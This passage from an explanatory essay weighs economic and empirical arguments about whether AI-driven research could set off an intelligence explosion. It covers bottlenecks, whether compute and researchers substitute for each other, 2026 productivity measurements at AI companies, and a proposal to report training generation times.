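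Enough of these gains can still add up to a lot. The tenfold limit in the bottleneck example also disappears if the AI can speed up the remaining step or do without it. Thorstad replies that a fast, sustained explosion requires the AI to overcome every major bottleneck, which he considers implausible. He is right that one step that can't be sped up is enough to slow the whole process. But he is describing a limit on speed, and Ord already considers a tenfold acceleration dangerous.

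Vinding extends the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. In the model he finds more plausible, people are one part of a huge network of tools, mines, factories and power stations, so better thinking helps, but the rest of the network still limits growth. In the other model, human thinking is the main thing holding back technology, so machines that think better than people will set off an explosion.

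Vinding supports the network model with historical evidence. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950 and have become better at many other tasks too. Yet growth in the world economy fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s, when it should have sped up if thinking were the main constraint. He considers each piece of evidence weak on its own but finds the combination fairly persuasive.

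Slower population growth explains a lot of that decline. The bottleneck argument also weakens Vinding's argument from the history of computing. If growth depends on many tasks and machines take over only some of them, the tasks left to people still limit growth, so we shouldn't expect an explosion until machines can do nearly everything. Seventy years of partial automation is therefore weak evidence about full automation. If robots did the work in the mines and factories, Vinding's network could also build more of itself, and by Binder's estimates it might double every year or two.

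Kording agrees with Vinding that intelligence and physical inputs work together, and that adding more of one brings smaller and smaller gains unless the other keeps up. His model with the economist Ioana Marinescu can produce anything from an explosion to almost no change, depending on how easily purely intellectual work can replace physical work. Kording expects something in between, though he says nobody is measuring how easily that replacement can happen.

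A reader of Kording's post replied that a lack of intelligence, rather than their motors and joints, may be the main thing limiting robots. If so, progress in AI would soon speed up physical work too. This is probably partly right. Better software could make existing robots more useful within weeks, but building a billion more would take years.

Even if Vinding and Kording are right about the economy, AI software could still improve very quickly while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year. The growth equation describes AI researchers working inside data centres, where the physical inputs are mostly chips and electricity.

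### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so the nearest equivalent of Kording's physical inputs is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Extra researchers might do this by choosing experiments more carefully or learning from smaller ones.

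One study looked at how AI companies respond to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company buys more of it per employee. If a 1% change in relative prices changes the ratio of computing to staff by more than 1%, economists call the two substitutes, and a company can make good progress with much more of one and little more of the other. If the ratio changes by less than 1%, they are complements, and adding a million researchers would help little without more computing.

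Whitfill and Wu collected estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. The response was 2.58%, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. But as AI models get larger, a full-scale experiment needs more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of full-scale experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, the response was −0.10%. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

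If computing and researchers are complements, the condition for an explosion is much stricter. Ideas would have to get easier to find over time (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, slightly on the other side of the boundary, though they call their results qualitatively similar in every check. The estimate based on full-scale experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments, which is what the estimate is about, never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly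 wrong as a result.

Even the assumed share is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A constant error would not affect the result, but we have little reason to think the share stayed constant for a decade.

If computing turns out to be the bottleneck, AI research would advance as fast as companies can get more chips. That isn't slow at present, since the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than one that needs only better software, because it also requires new factories and power stations.

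### What the measurements of 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether AI progress has started to sustain its own acceleration, meaning that it would speed up even if companies added no more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimates, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. If ideas get harder to find at the rate in the table above, each 4.5-point gain must at least double research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

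Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. That is below the threshold of 15% per point, which would have required them to become about nine times as productive.

The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which is 2% to 4% per point over 16 points. People's work is also only part of research effort, so doubling their productivity doesn't double the total effort.

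But the recent rate could be higher than the average over 16 points. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

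The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 2.5 times for the first stage of training large models and ten times for AI development as a whole. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would be about 18% with the 2.5-times estimate and 7% with the ten-times estimate. The 9% reported by Anthropic's staff would already exceed the lower threshold. The finding that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration is therefore only the best current guess.

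Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if the figure is right, it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work goes. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

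The parts of research that AI takes over first may also be the easiest to automate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker or software tests, and worst where the AI has to judge its own work. In nearly all the papers, the system improved against a fixed outside standard, usually while people checked the results. The survey could not cover AI companies' unpublished work, which may be the most advanced.

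This pattern would fit a growth spurt. An AI could become extremely good at making software run faster, because it can check the result by timing it, yet remain poor at judging which research problems matter. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near future, progress is more likely to speed up in such narrow abilities than in all abilities at once. They add that a narrow system might still discover something that makes AI better at everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

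Better measurements would help, but Ord warns that measurements over a limited range can't settle whether an explosion will happen. Ideas could later become harder or easier to find, and near the boundary a small error in the exponent completely changes the forecast. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Outsiders would then have some warning if the rounds got shorter, for example from months to weeks.
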